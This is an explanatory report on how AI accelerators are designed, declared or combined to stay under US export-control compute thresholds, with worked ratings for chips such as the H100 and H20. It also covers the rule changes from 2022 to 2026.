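# Gaming AI Compute Metrics Through Low-Precision Formats, Sparsity and Chip Partitioning

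## What compute limits count, and what it means to game one

A compute limit is a legal ceiling on the performance of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. The best-known example is the US rule that, since October 2022, has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and applies US export controls, identifies those chips by a few numbers that an engineer can calculate from a specification sheet. Several proposed international AI treaties would use similar numbers.

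A chip can stay below a compute limit and still do much of the work that worried the regulator. A designer, buyer or state games the limit by deliberately keeping the rated figure low and getting capability from whatever that figure doesn't count.

### What an accelerator does, and what it needs

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. By convention, this counts as two operations. An accelerator is fast because it does many of these steps at once. The first Tensor Cores, the matrix units that NVIDIA added to its GPUs in 2017, each multiplied two four-by-four matrices in one clock cycle, which takes 64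 multiply-accumulates (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Vendors add up the operations of all such units on a chip and state the total in trillions per second, as TOPS for integers or TFLOPS for floating-point numbers.

Models use this arithmetic for both training and inference. During training, the chip runs huge batches of examples through the model and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. During inference, when the model is in use, the weights stay fixed and a language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The two jobs place very different demands on the hardware, and how well a buyer can do either depends on four resources.

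Of a chip's compute limits, arithmetic speed is the one vendors advertise. It depends on the number format, which sets the type of each number and how many bits encode it. FP16 is 16-bit floating point, INT8 is 8-bit integer, and FP4 is 4-bit floating point. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed but reduces precision. The gain can be larger, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that FP4 runs about 3.1 times as fast as FP8 on NVIDIA's B300. Many chips also have a sparse mode, which skips zeros in the matrices, so a vendor can quote a dense figure (every entry computed) and a higher sparse one for the same chip.

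Memory capacity determines how large a model fits, and memory bandwidth determines how quickly the weights reach the arithmetic units. A small amount of very fast memory, called SRAM, sits on the chip itself in registers and caches. The rest is DRAM beside the processor, either high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a very wide connection to the processor, or the cheaper and slower GDDR common on gaming cards. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that across NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, FP16 arithmetic performance doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. The arithmetic units on newer chips are therefore more likely to sit idle waiting for data.

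Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Developers spread large models over many accelerators that constantly exchange partial results, so a slow link delays them all. The last quantity is the number of chips, which can make up for much of the weakness of each chip if the links between them are fast enough.

Anyone who writes a limit on the number of chips has to decide what counts as one chip. A die is a single piece of silicon, a package holds one or more dies, and a board carries one or more packages. Chip-printing equipment cannot make a die larger than a fixed size, so with its Blackwell generation of 2024 NVIDIA began to put several dies in a package, with a link between them fast enough that they work as one GPU. NVIDIA had sold boards with more than one GPU die years earlier, such as the K80, but those dies were connected through a slower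 switch. Whether two dies count as one chip or two therefore depends partly on how fast the connection between them is.

### Why regulators count only a few things

BIS is concerned with what chips make possible, including the design of weapons and surveillance systems. It cannot measure that at the border, so it uses computing power as a proxy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that make computing power a convenient proxy: it is detectable, because training needs large, power-hungry buildings; excludable, because governments can withhold chips; and quantifiable, because people can count operations. Data and algorithms are much worse on all three. The European Union's AI Act also uses computing power as a proxy, with extra duties for general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That figure describes a finished training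 run, whereas an export limit has to sort chips before anyone has used them.

An exporter has to classify a product before shipping it, and a second engineer or a court has to be able to reach the same answer. This pushes the regulator towards very simple measures. Companies complained that the 2022 rule allowed several ways of calculating a chip's operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) with a revised measure, total processing performance (TPP), and what it called "clear, objective criteria" for calculating it. TPP is roughly operations per second times the bit length of the inputs.

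Timing real programs would measure capability more closely, but the result would depend on the software, the model and how hard the tester tried. When Del Sozzo and colleagues compared GPUs across nearly two decades, they instead used theoretical peaks, which real programs may never reach, because peaks are comparable between products and over time. That choice introduces some inaccuracy into a historical comparison, but it is a bigger problem for a regulator, because the people being regulated can read the definition and design around it.

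The US chip rule has never counted all four resources. In 2022 it covered a chip only if the chip exceeded both an arithmetic threshold and an interconnect threshold, so reducing either was enough to avoid it. NVIDIA reduced interconnect speed on its A800 and H800. In 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains the change as a response to buyers replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the limits on computing chips still left out memory size and speed, although both matter a great deal for AI.

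### How a gap opens: an invented example

Suppose a regulator bans exports of any chip above 1,000 TOPS and considers no other metric. A vendor has two designs, each with enough memory to hold a model of 100 billion one-byte weights.

To produce one token for one user, a chip must read all 100 gigabytes of weights and do about two operations per weight, 200 billion in all. The step cannot finish before the slower of these two jobs:

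time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic rate) and (bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

If the chip handles 4,096 tokens together, as it might in training, it still reads the weights only once but does 4,096 times the arithmetic.

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,200 TOPS | 950 TOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Exportable under the limit | No | Yes |
| Shortest time, one token for one user | 50 ms | 25 ms |
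| Shortest time, 4,096 tokens together | 683 ms | 862 ms |

For the batch job, the limit does roughly what the regulator wanted, because chip B is about a quarter slower. But when answering a single user, the banned chip runs at half the speed of the permitted one, because arithmetic takes less than 1% of the time and the limit counts only arithmetic. Nobody has lied, and a regulator worried about training might even be content with this result, so a chip that meets a limit has to be judged against a stated purpose.

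Buying more chips widens the gap further. Ten of chip B supply 9,500 TOPS, almost the same as eight of chip A, and if the links between them are good, the buyer loses little except money and electricity.

### Lawful design, misdeclaration and smuggling

Chip B is an example of designing to the limit. The vendor states the rating truthfully, and the sale is legal. In misdeclaration, the chip exceeds the limit, but the seller or designer reports a lower rating. In smuggling, no one disputes that the chip exceeds the limit, but someone moves it to a forbidden buyer anyway.

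The distinction matters because each act leaves different evidence. An assessor can find lawful design by reading specifications and doing calculations, misdeclaration by measuring the hardware, and smuggling by checking where the chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The alleged scheme placed dummy servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, where inspectors expected to find machines that had already gone to China. Recalculating a chip's rating would not have exposed this scheme, and the location checks the paper recommends would not flag chip B.

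For judging a chip, the border between lawful design and misdeclaration matters more than smuggling, and it is blurred in at least three places. Under the US rule, a chip that supports several number formats is rated at the highest TPP that any of them gives, so a vendor who does not disclose a fast format has misdeclared the chip, however modest its advertised use. A firmware limit, which is a cap imposed by software on the chip or board, can make a rating accurate at sale, but only until the buyer removes the cap. The 2023 rule also exempts chips with a TPP under 4,800 if they are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", a condition that depends partly on the vendor's intent and marketing.

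Selling a permitted product can also be illegal, depending on what the seller knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security told one commenter that selling a supercomputer is not in itself an offence under the end-use rules, but that selling one while knowing that a violation is about to occur could be. Avellar and Grunewald summarise the agency's guidance as requiring exporters to ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and forbidding them to avoid learning the answers.

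When one way around a limit is closed, people tend to turn to another. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the 2023 revision covered the relevant chips well enough that widespread smuggling replaced legal circumvention. They take this as evidence that imperfect thresholds can still work. Their point is fair for limits on arithmetic performance, but "replaced" is probably too strong, because the chip limits still didn't cover memory and NVIDIA went on to design more chips for export.

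### Who gains from the gap

The vendor wants to keep a market. Once it has paid for a design, a reduced version costs little extra, and the vendor can leave any resource the regulator does not count at full strength. The buyer wants the permitted chip that best suits its job, and it can buy more of them to make up for their lower performance. BIS added a second, lower tier of controlled chips in 2023 because a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use them to train large AI systems. Ansari observes that the controls rely on some way to stop buyers from combining weaker chips into an equivalent system, but do not provide one.

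The same limits can also affect a chip designer in a restricted country. It may want to use a foreign foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, because domestic production is scarce. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the capacity of Chinese firms such as Huawei at 5.3% of NVIDIA's in 2025. US rules cover many foreign factories that use American technology or tools, so the foundry has to ask whether a chip exceeds the limit before making it. The designer knows this far better than the foundry does, which gives it a reason to design just under the limit and, if that would sacrifice too much performance, a temptation to understate the chip's rating.

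A state under a treaty would have different incentives, which would depend on the treaty's wording. An export threshold applies to each chip separately, so it rewards keeping every chip just below the threshold and buying as many as possible. A national cap applies to a total, so it rewards getting the most out of each counted unit. Of the two invented chips described earlier, a state that wants to train models would pick chip A under a cap of 1,000 chips. Under a cap of 1.2 million TOPS, it could hold either 1,000 of chip A or 1,263 of chip B. Both fleets would have the same arithmetic capacity, but at one user per chip the chip B fleet would produce about 50,000 tokens per second and the chip A fleet only 20,000. A cap on arithmetic therefore favours chips with as much uncounted memory as the designer can attach.

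Treaty proposals often combine the two. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international council that would set thresholds for arithmetic, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed, and decide how many chips each class of buyer may receive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every new AI chip "in scope" from fabrication to installation. According to the paper, this is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts; only three, for instance, produce HBM. Both proposals still need a threshold for which chips count, so there is still an incentive to stay below it. Aarne and Petrie expect that states might stockpile legal, unmonitored chips and build powerful clusters out of them. They suggest setting a low threshold for registration, since keeping a register is cheap, and renegotiating the thresholds as technology changes. They would probably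 exempt consumer GPUs, because they think the total stock is too small for this kind of stockpiling and a buyer collecting a large share of it would be conspicuous.

### The routes, in the order of checking

If a chip meets its limit on paper, an assessor can check for the possible ways of gaming that limit as follows, starting with those that a specification sheet may reveal.

1. **Number formats.** The chip gains useful speed from a format that the measure undercounts or that the declared rating omits.
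2. **Sparsity.** The rating covers dense arithmetic, and the chip does more useful work by skipping zeros.
3. **Quantity.** The buyer links many permitted chips, which together do the work of fewer, stronger ones.
4. **Memory and interconnect.** The designer holds arithmetic below the limit and puts the effort into memory size, memory speed or links to other chips.
5. **Unusual processors.** The chip computes inside its memory, or with analog or optical signals, so that the standard way of counting operations fits it badly.
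6. **Unlocking.** The hardware can exceed its rating, and only firmware or a setting holds it back.

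## Rating a chip under the United States rule

All six checks start from the chip's official rating, because an assessor has to know what the rating counts to find what it leaves out. Under the US rule, the rating comes from entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of controlled product a classification number. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful computing chips, and 3A090.b covers a band below them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the entry in October 2023 and put most of the detail in technical notes under the thresholds.

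### Total processing performance and density

The main number is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the integrated circuit

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The TOPS or TFLOPS figure on a data sheet normally includes the factor of 2 already, so an assessor who starts from that figure should multiply it only by the bit length.

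The rule uses the bit length of the larger input to the multiplication. A unit that multiplies a 16-bit number by a 4-bit number has a bit length of 16. The width of the running total, often 32 bits, does not affect the bit length.

Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on a common scale. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits. Halving the bits often doesn't exactly double the speed, so TPP can differ between formats, and the assessor has to calculate it for each one and keep the highest. NVIDIA's B300 has unusually fast FP4, so its 4-bit rating is about 1.55 times its 8-bit rating, and rating it at 8 bits would understate its TPP by about a third. If the chip has a sparse mode, only the dense figure counts.

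The other number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes all of every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional kind that modern manufacturing processes use. Memory dies do not count, and neither do logic dies with older, flat transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap older dies to the package. Within a counted die, caches and disabled circuits count as much as working arithmetic units. A vendor that switches off half of a chip's arithmetic units therefore halves both the chip's TPP and its performance density.

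### Where the thresholds fall

A chip falls under 3A090.a if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, at any density, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

It falls under 3A090.b if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

For a data-centre chip, the combined result is:

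| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Outside | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

The density limits amount to minimum die areas. A chip just under 2,400 TPP stays outside 3A090 if it has more than 750 mm² of applicable die area. The minimum jumps to 1,500 mm² at 2,400 TPP and reaches about 3,000 mm² just under 4,800. A single die cannot be much larger than about 850 mm², so in practice a data-centre chip with one die must stay below 2,400 TPP, or 150 dense TFLOPS at 16 bits, rather than the better-known 4,800. A chip with a higher TPP needs at least two large dies to stay outside 3A090, which makes it more expensive.

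"Outside" here means outside 3A090. A separate entry, 3A991.p, covers chips with at least 8 TOPS, or with at least 150 gigabytes per second of data transfer to and from chips other than volatile memory. That entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which restrict far fewer destinations. The rules on end uses and end users still apply to chips outside 3A090.

### The H100 as a worked example

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, is far above the thresholds, but it makes a good test of the method because its specifications are public. The faster, server-module version has 132 processor blocks. Each block can do 2,048 dense 16-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, and the clock runs at about 1.83 GHz for this work:

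132 × 2,048 × 1.83 billion ≈ 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second

Doubling this gives NVIDIA's dense figure of about 989 TFLOPS. The rating follows:

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP is the same at both. NVIDIA's data sheet lists the 16-bit speed with sparsity, 1,979 TFLOPS, and an assessor who missed the footnote about sparsity would calculate a TPP of nearly 31,700.

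The H100 has one logic die of about 814 mm², all of it applicable:

Performance density = 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The H100's TPP and performance density are therefore each more than three times their thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92. A press estimate provides a rough check on the TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch as reporting that 12 million TPP corresponds to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 TPP per chip.

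To move the same die from 3A090.a to 3A090.b, the vendor would have to cut its TPP to just under 4,800, about 30% of the original. The density would then be about 5.9, so a die of this size reaches both thresholds in 3A090.a at almost the same TPP. To take the die out of 3A090 altogether, the vendor would have to cut the TPP to below 2,400, or about 15% of the original.

### Judgments hidden in the notes

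The arithmetic is simple once the assessor has the inputs, but choosing the inputs takes some judgment.

Under the rule's notes, the rate is the highest theoretically possible, which is assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in a brochure or "annual" (apparently a misprint for "manual"). The two will agree for most products. If a brochure understates the hardware, using the theoretical maximum seems the better reading of the rule, since the published claim is only a convenient way to find it. But an exporter who didn't design the chip may have little information beyond that claim. An assessor who suspects an understatement can calculate the rate from the number of units, their width and the clock speed, as for the H100. Clock speed is the least certain of these, because firmware can hold it below what the circuits can sustain.

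The formula adds up all processing units on the chip, but the notes do not define "processing unit". Besides its Tensor Cores, the H100 has ordinary arithmetic cores that deliver about 67 TFLOPS at 32 bits, or about 2,100 TPP. Counting them, as a literal reading requires, would bring the total to almost 18,000. The usual figure of about 16,000 leaves them out, and it fits the estimate of 750 chips much better. Including these cores does not change the H100's classification, but a similar addition could change that of a chip close to a threshold. An increase of 14% would take a chip from 4,500 to more than 5,100, so an assessor should calculate the rating both ways and note whether the result changes.

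A package with several dies appears to count as one integrated circuit, because the regulations list multichip circuits among the types of integrated circuit and the definition of applicable area refers to "logic dies" in the plural. Circuits on a board are rated separately. Entry 4A090, which covers computers and electronic assemblies, applies if any one circuit inside meets 3A090.a.

Suppose a die has a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 700 mm², which gives it a density of about 2.9. The die is outside 3A090 if it is sold in its own package. Two of them in one package have a TPP of 4,000 at the same density and fall under 3A090.b, and three in one package fall under 3A090.a. A board carrying three separate packages remains outside, even if the links between them are very fast, because the thresholds apply to each package separately.

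**Is it a data-centre chip?** Chips that are not data-centre products are exempt from all of 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,700 and a 600 mm² die has a density of 7.8. It would fall under 3A090.a as a data-centre product, but it is exempt as a gaming product, even if a buyer installs it in a server hall. A computer does not become controlled under the related entries just because it contains an exempt chip.

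Exporters can claim this exemption without prior approval. The closest guide to the evidence the agency would want is a procedure for certain chips that 3A090 does cover. Exporters can ship some of them to China without a licence if they notify the agency first and it raises no objection within 25 days. The procedure was open to data-centre chips in 3A090.b and to other chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) specified that a notice must give the chip's TPP and density and include a data sheet or other document showing what the chip was designed for and how the vendor markets it. An assessor would do well to collect the same documents when an exporter claims the exemption, including any advertising aimed at server builders.

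### Whether the 2023 numbers still stand

BIS has amended the entry several times since October 2023. The April 2024 corrections mostly fixed drafting errors, such as references to a note that did not exist, but they also closed a loophole. The 2023 rule had moved computers containing a 3A090 chip to a separate paragraph with its own licence exceptions, so an exporter could have made a controlled computer easier to ship by adding such a chip. BIS restored the older controls on those computers.

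In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added paragraph 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory and does not affect the TPP calculation.

The January 2025 change matters more for rating a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added a note to 3A090.a for foundries and companies that package and test chips. If an advanced logic chip comes from a designer that is neither "approved" nor "authorized", the foundry must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres, and a low TPP on the designer's specification sheet is no longer enough to show otherwise.

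One way to overcome the presumption was to count transistors, which a manufacturer can estimate without relying on the designer's account of the chip's speed. For packaged chips without high-bandwidth memory, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes a limit of 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027, rising to 40 billion from 2029; the H100 has about 80 billion.

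The latest amendment, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came out on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it removes two of the ways around the presumption for designers based in, or with an ultimate parent in, China and a number of other countries. Those designers must now generally be approved or authorized. For a Chinese company that wants to use a foreign foundry, its own status may therefore matter more than whether its chip has a TPP of 1,500 or 5,000.

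The same rule rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide and which BIS never enforced. It also adds new requirements that use TPP. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP of controlled computing to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Some exporters to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, must also file monthly reports of the TPP and quantity of what they ship.

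None of this appears to change the thresholds. No new TPP or density limit for individual chips appears in the National Law Review's account, or in the lists of changes in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The October 2023 parameters therefore very probably still applied in December 2026. Since BIS can amend them with immediate effect, anyone classifying a real product should check 3A090 in the current Export Administration Regulations (supplement no. 1 to part 774) on the day of export.

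## Chips redesigned to fit each export rule, 2022 to 2026

Chip designers responded to the first three sets of US limits with products that fell just outside them. In January 2026, BIS instead set a new limit just above chips already on sale. The table pairs each chip with the limit it came closest to.

TPP and density are calculated from die areas and the manufacturers' dense figures for matrix arithmetic, as in the H100 example. The links column gives the total bandwidth, in both directions, of all connections to other chips, including PCIe, the bus between a GPU and its host computer. An asterisk marks a figure based on press reports or inference.

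| Chip and date | TPP | Density | DRAM, GB | DRAM, GB/s | Links, GB/s | Nearest limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (Nov 2022) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 80 | 2,039 | 464 | Links, 600 | 23% |
| H800 (Mar 2023) | 15,800 | 19.4 | 80 | 3,350 | 528 | Links, 600 | 12% |
| Biren BR100, restated (late 2022) | 16,400 | 15.3 | 64 | 1,640 | 576* | Links, 600 | 4% |
| RTX 4090D (Dec 2023) | 4,707 | 7.7 | 24 | 1,008 | 64 | TPP, 4,800 | 2% |
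| H20 (early 2024) | 2,368 | 2.9 | 96 | 4,000 | 1,028 | TPP, 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 (early 2024) | 1,912 | 3.1 | 48 | 864 | 64 | Density, 3.2 | 2% |
| L2 (early 2024) | 1,544 | 5.2 | 24 | 300 | 64 | TPP, 1,600 | 3.5% |
| RTX 5090D (Jan 2025) | 4,750 | 6.3 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 | TPP, 4,800 | 1% |
| RTX 5090D V2 (Aug 2025) | 4,750 | 6.3 | 24 | 1,344 | 128 | TPP, 4,800; DRAM, 1,400* | 1%; 4% |
| RTX Pro 6000D (mid-2025) | below 2,400* | below 3.2* | 84* | 1,398* | 128* | DRAM, 1,400* | 0.1% |
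| H200 (2024) | 15,800 | 19.4 | 141 | 4,800 | 1,028 | TPP, 21,000 | 25% |
| AMD MI325X (late 2024) | 20,900 | not tested | 256 | 6,000 | 1,024 | TPP, 21,000 | 0.4% |

### October 2022: arithmetic and links together

The first rule controlled chips that met two thresholds: TOPS multiplied by bit length of at least 4,800, and a transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s to and from other chips, excluding ordinary memory. It also covered chips programmable to reach that rate, so a vendor could not avoid the rule by lowering the link speed in a setting.

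The two numbers correspond to the A100, NVIDIA's leading data-centre GPU of 2020, which scores 4,992 and has 600 GB/s of chip-to-chip links. The US government had already told NVIDIA by letter in August 2022 that it needed a licence to sell chips at roughly that level to China, so the company's first redesign was in production before the public rule appeared.

To take the A100 out of the rule, NVIDIA cut its link bandwidth from 600 to 400 GB/s and called the result the A800, which multiplies matrices exactly as fast as the original. Cutting the A100's arithmetic speed by about 4% would also have worked. For the newer H100, getting below the rule's threshold of 4,800 would have meant cutting arithmetic speed by 70%. The H800 keeps the H100's full AI arithmetic speed, with link bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. NVIDIA also reduced the H800's 64-bit arithmetic speed to almost nothing, which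 matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

Software can recover some of the training speed lost to slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The same threshold affected Biren, a Chinese chip designer, because its Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, could not make a controlled chip for it without a licence. In November 2022, journalists reported, based on archived and current versions of Biren's website, that the stated transfer rate of its BR100 had dropped from 640 to 576 GB/s. The 64 GB/s difference is the speed of one of the chip's eight links. Biren may have permanently disabled a link, which would have been lawful design of the same kind as the A800, or changed only the website, which would have been misdeclaration. The published figures fit both explanations, so only an examination of the chips could show which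 was correct.

The question lost most of its practical importance in October 2023, when BIS put Biren and another Chinese GPU designer, Moore Threads, on the Entity List, its list of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Foundries then needed a licence to ship chips to Biren, regardless of the chips' specifications.

### October 2023: density replaces the link test

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its 2023 rule that some chips outside the first limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule removed the link test and kept the 4,800 threshold.

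That was enough to catch the A800 and H800, because both already had a TPP above 4,800. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials credited the new density threshold with capturing them. Both chips exceed that threshold too, but the rule would have covered them without it.

The density limit mattered for smaller chips such as NVIDIA's L4, which has a TPP of only about 1,940 but, on a 295 mm² die, a density of 6.6, above the 5.92 limit. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600, but that this change alone would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. The rule uses density to separate new chips from old ones and a data-centre condition to separate server chips from gaming cards. CSET is inferring the motive, but its explanation fits the structure of the rule well.

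NVIDIA responded with three data-centre chips. It evidently chose three dies it already made and limited each one's TPP to just below the ceiling for its area. That ceiling rises from 1,600 for a small die to 2,400 for the largest. The L2 has a 295 mm² die, a ceiling of 1,600 and a TPP of 1,544. The L20 has a die of about 609 mm², a ceiling of roughly 1,950 (3.2 times its area) and a TPP of 1,912. The H20 uses the H100's 814 mm² die, so its ceiling is 2,400, and its TPP is 2,368.

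The H20 does arithmetic at 15% of the H100's speed. NVIDIA had cut link speed on the H800, but it kept the full 900 GB/s on the H20 because BIS no longer counted link speed. The H20 also has more memory than the H100 (96 GB against 80 GB), and that memory is faster (4,000 GB/s against 3,350 GB/s). The chip is poor for training but good for answering users, where memory speed often limits performance.

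In practice, BIS seems to count only a GPU's matrix units towards TPP, not its ordinary arithmetic cores. The H20's ordinary cores deliver about 44 TFLOPS at 32 bits. Counting them would add 1,400 to its TPP, raise its density to about 4.6 and put it in 3A090.b. But BIS let NVIDIA sell the H20 without a licence for more than a year, and later restricted it on other grounds.

Under CSET's stricter reading of the rule, an exporter has to add up TPP and density across a whole circuit board, because the regulations define "integrated circuit" broadly enough to include several packages bonded to one board. If CSET is right, a board with several separately packaged chips can be controlled even when each chip is below the thresholds. This conflicts with rating each package separately, so an exporter of such a board should ask BIS for a ruling. The NVIDIA chips in the table are unaffected because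 each comes as one package on its own card or module.

A securities filing by NVIDIA, reported in The FPS Review's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China*, listed the RTX 4090 gaming card among the affected products, along with the A800 and H800. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, too high for the exemption for chips outside data centres. NVIDIA then released the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of 4,707. A generation later, it reduced the RTX 5090's TPP from about 6,700 to 4,750 in the RTX 5090D by capping AI arithmetic, and kept the same memory bandwidth.

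Both cards have densities above 5.92, so their exemption depends entirely on how NVIDIA designs and markets them. CSET expects regulators and lawyers to look for features that only a server needs, such as a high-bandwidth socket, and for data-centre claims in press releases and datasheets.

### April 2025: the uncounted resource becomes the limit

On 9 April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or combination of the two, to China. NVIDIA disclosed this in a securities filing and said the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD reported a similar requirement for its own export chip, the MI308.

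BIS did this by letter, without amending 3A090, so the regulation contains no bandwidth figures to check a chip against. Press and analysts' accounts of the letters describe three thresholds, any one of which brings a chip under the licence requirement:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- a total of 1,700 GB/s or more for the two together.

The products' specifications offer a partial check on the reported thresholds. If those thresholds are right, the H20's memory bandwidth, at almost three times the first threshold, is enough by itself to restrict the chip, while its links, at 1,028 GB/s, fall just under the second. The RTX 5090D, with 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth, also exceeds the first threshold. In August 2025 NVIDIA replaced it with the RTX 5090D V2, which has the same arithmetic performance but 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB,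 with a bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s. Press reports put the RTX Pro 6000D, a server card based on the same generation of chip, at 1,398 GB/s.

The figure of 1,344 is weak evidence on its own, because it is what the older card's memory delivers over a connection three-quarters as wide. A card at 1,398 is much harder to explain without a limit of 1,400, although the same people may have described both the card and the threshold to reporters. No known redesign comes close to the other two numbers, 1,100 and 1,700, so they are less certain.

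The RTX Pro 6000D also had to meet the 2023 thresholds because NVIDIA sold it for servers. Its die measures about 750 mm², and at that size the density limit corresponds to a TPP of 2,400, the same as the TPP limit. Its TPP must therefore be below 2,400 if it is outside 3A090, and the table's inferred figures are based on this limit.

The letter gave NVIDIA no grace period for filling existing orders, and the company wrote down $4.5 billion on H20 stock that had no other buyers, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). NVIDIA expected to lose another $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. In PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*, Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, rules out a further redesign of Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H20: "We cannot reduce Hopper further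 to comply."

This was probably a commercial judgment more than a technical one. NVIDIA could presumably cut the H100 down to meet the limits, but few people would want to buy the result. The H100 gets its 3,350 GB/s of memory bandwidth from five stacks of memory. Two stacks would provide about 1,340 GB/s, under the reported limit, and four of its eighteen chip-to-chip links plus PCIe would bring the total to about 1,670 GB/s, just under 1,700. That chip would have only 32 GB of memory, as much as a gaming card, and would still need the H20's cut in arithmetic performance.

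The US government relented within months, and in July 2025 NVIDIA announced that it would be granted licences for the H20. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Huang agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from AI chip sales in China.

### January 2026: a line drawn around existing chips

In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into the regulations on 15 January. A chip with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s still needs a licence for export to China, but BIS now reviews the application case by case instead of presuming refusal.

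The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits. The MI325X delivers about 1,307 dense TFLOPS at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900, 0.4% below the limit of 21,000. BIS almost certainly chose that limit with the MI325X in mind. A narrow margin therefore doesn't prove that a designer aimed at a limit, and an assessor should check whether the chip or the limit came first.

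This time BIS published definitions of DRAM and interconnect bandwidth, so that a vendor cannot leave traffic out of both. Total DRAM bandwidth covers all traffic between the chip and DRAM, whether the memory is in the chip's package, like HBM, or elsewhere on the board, like GDDR. Traffic to DRAM that the chip reaches over an interconnect may count as interconnect bandwidth instead, but it must count as one or the other. Interconnect bandwidth covers both directions of all inputs and outputs, including the system bus, but excludes connections to other chips in the same package. An applicant must declare interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the DRAM in the package and peak power use, but the rule sets no limit on any of these.

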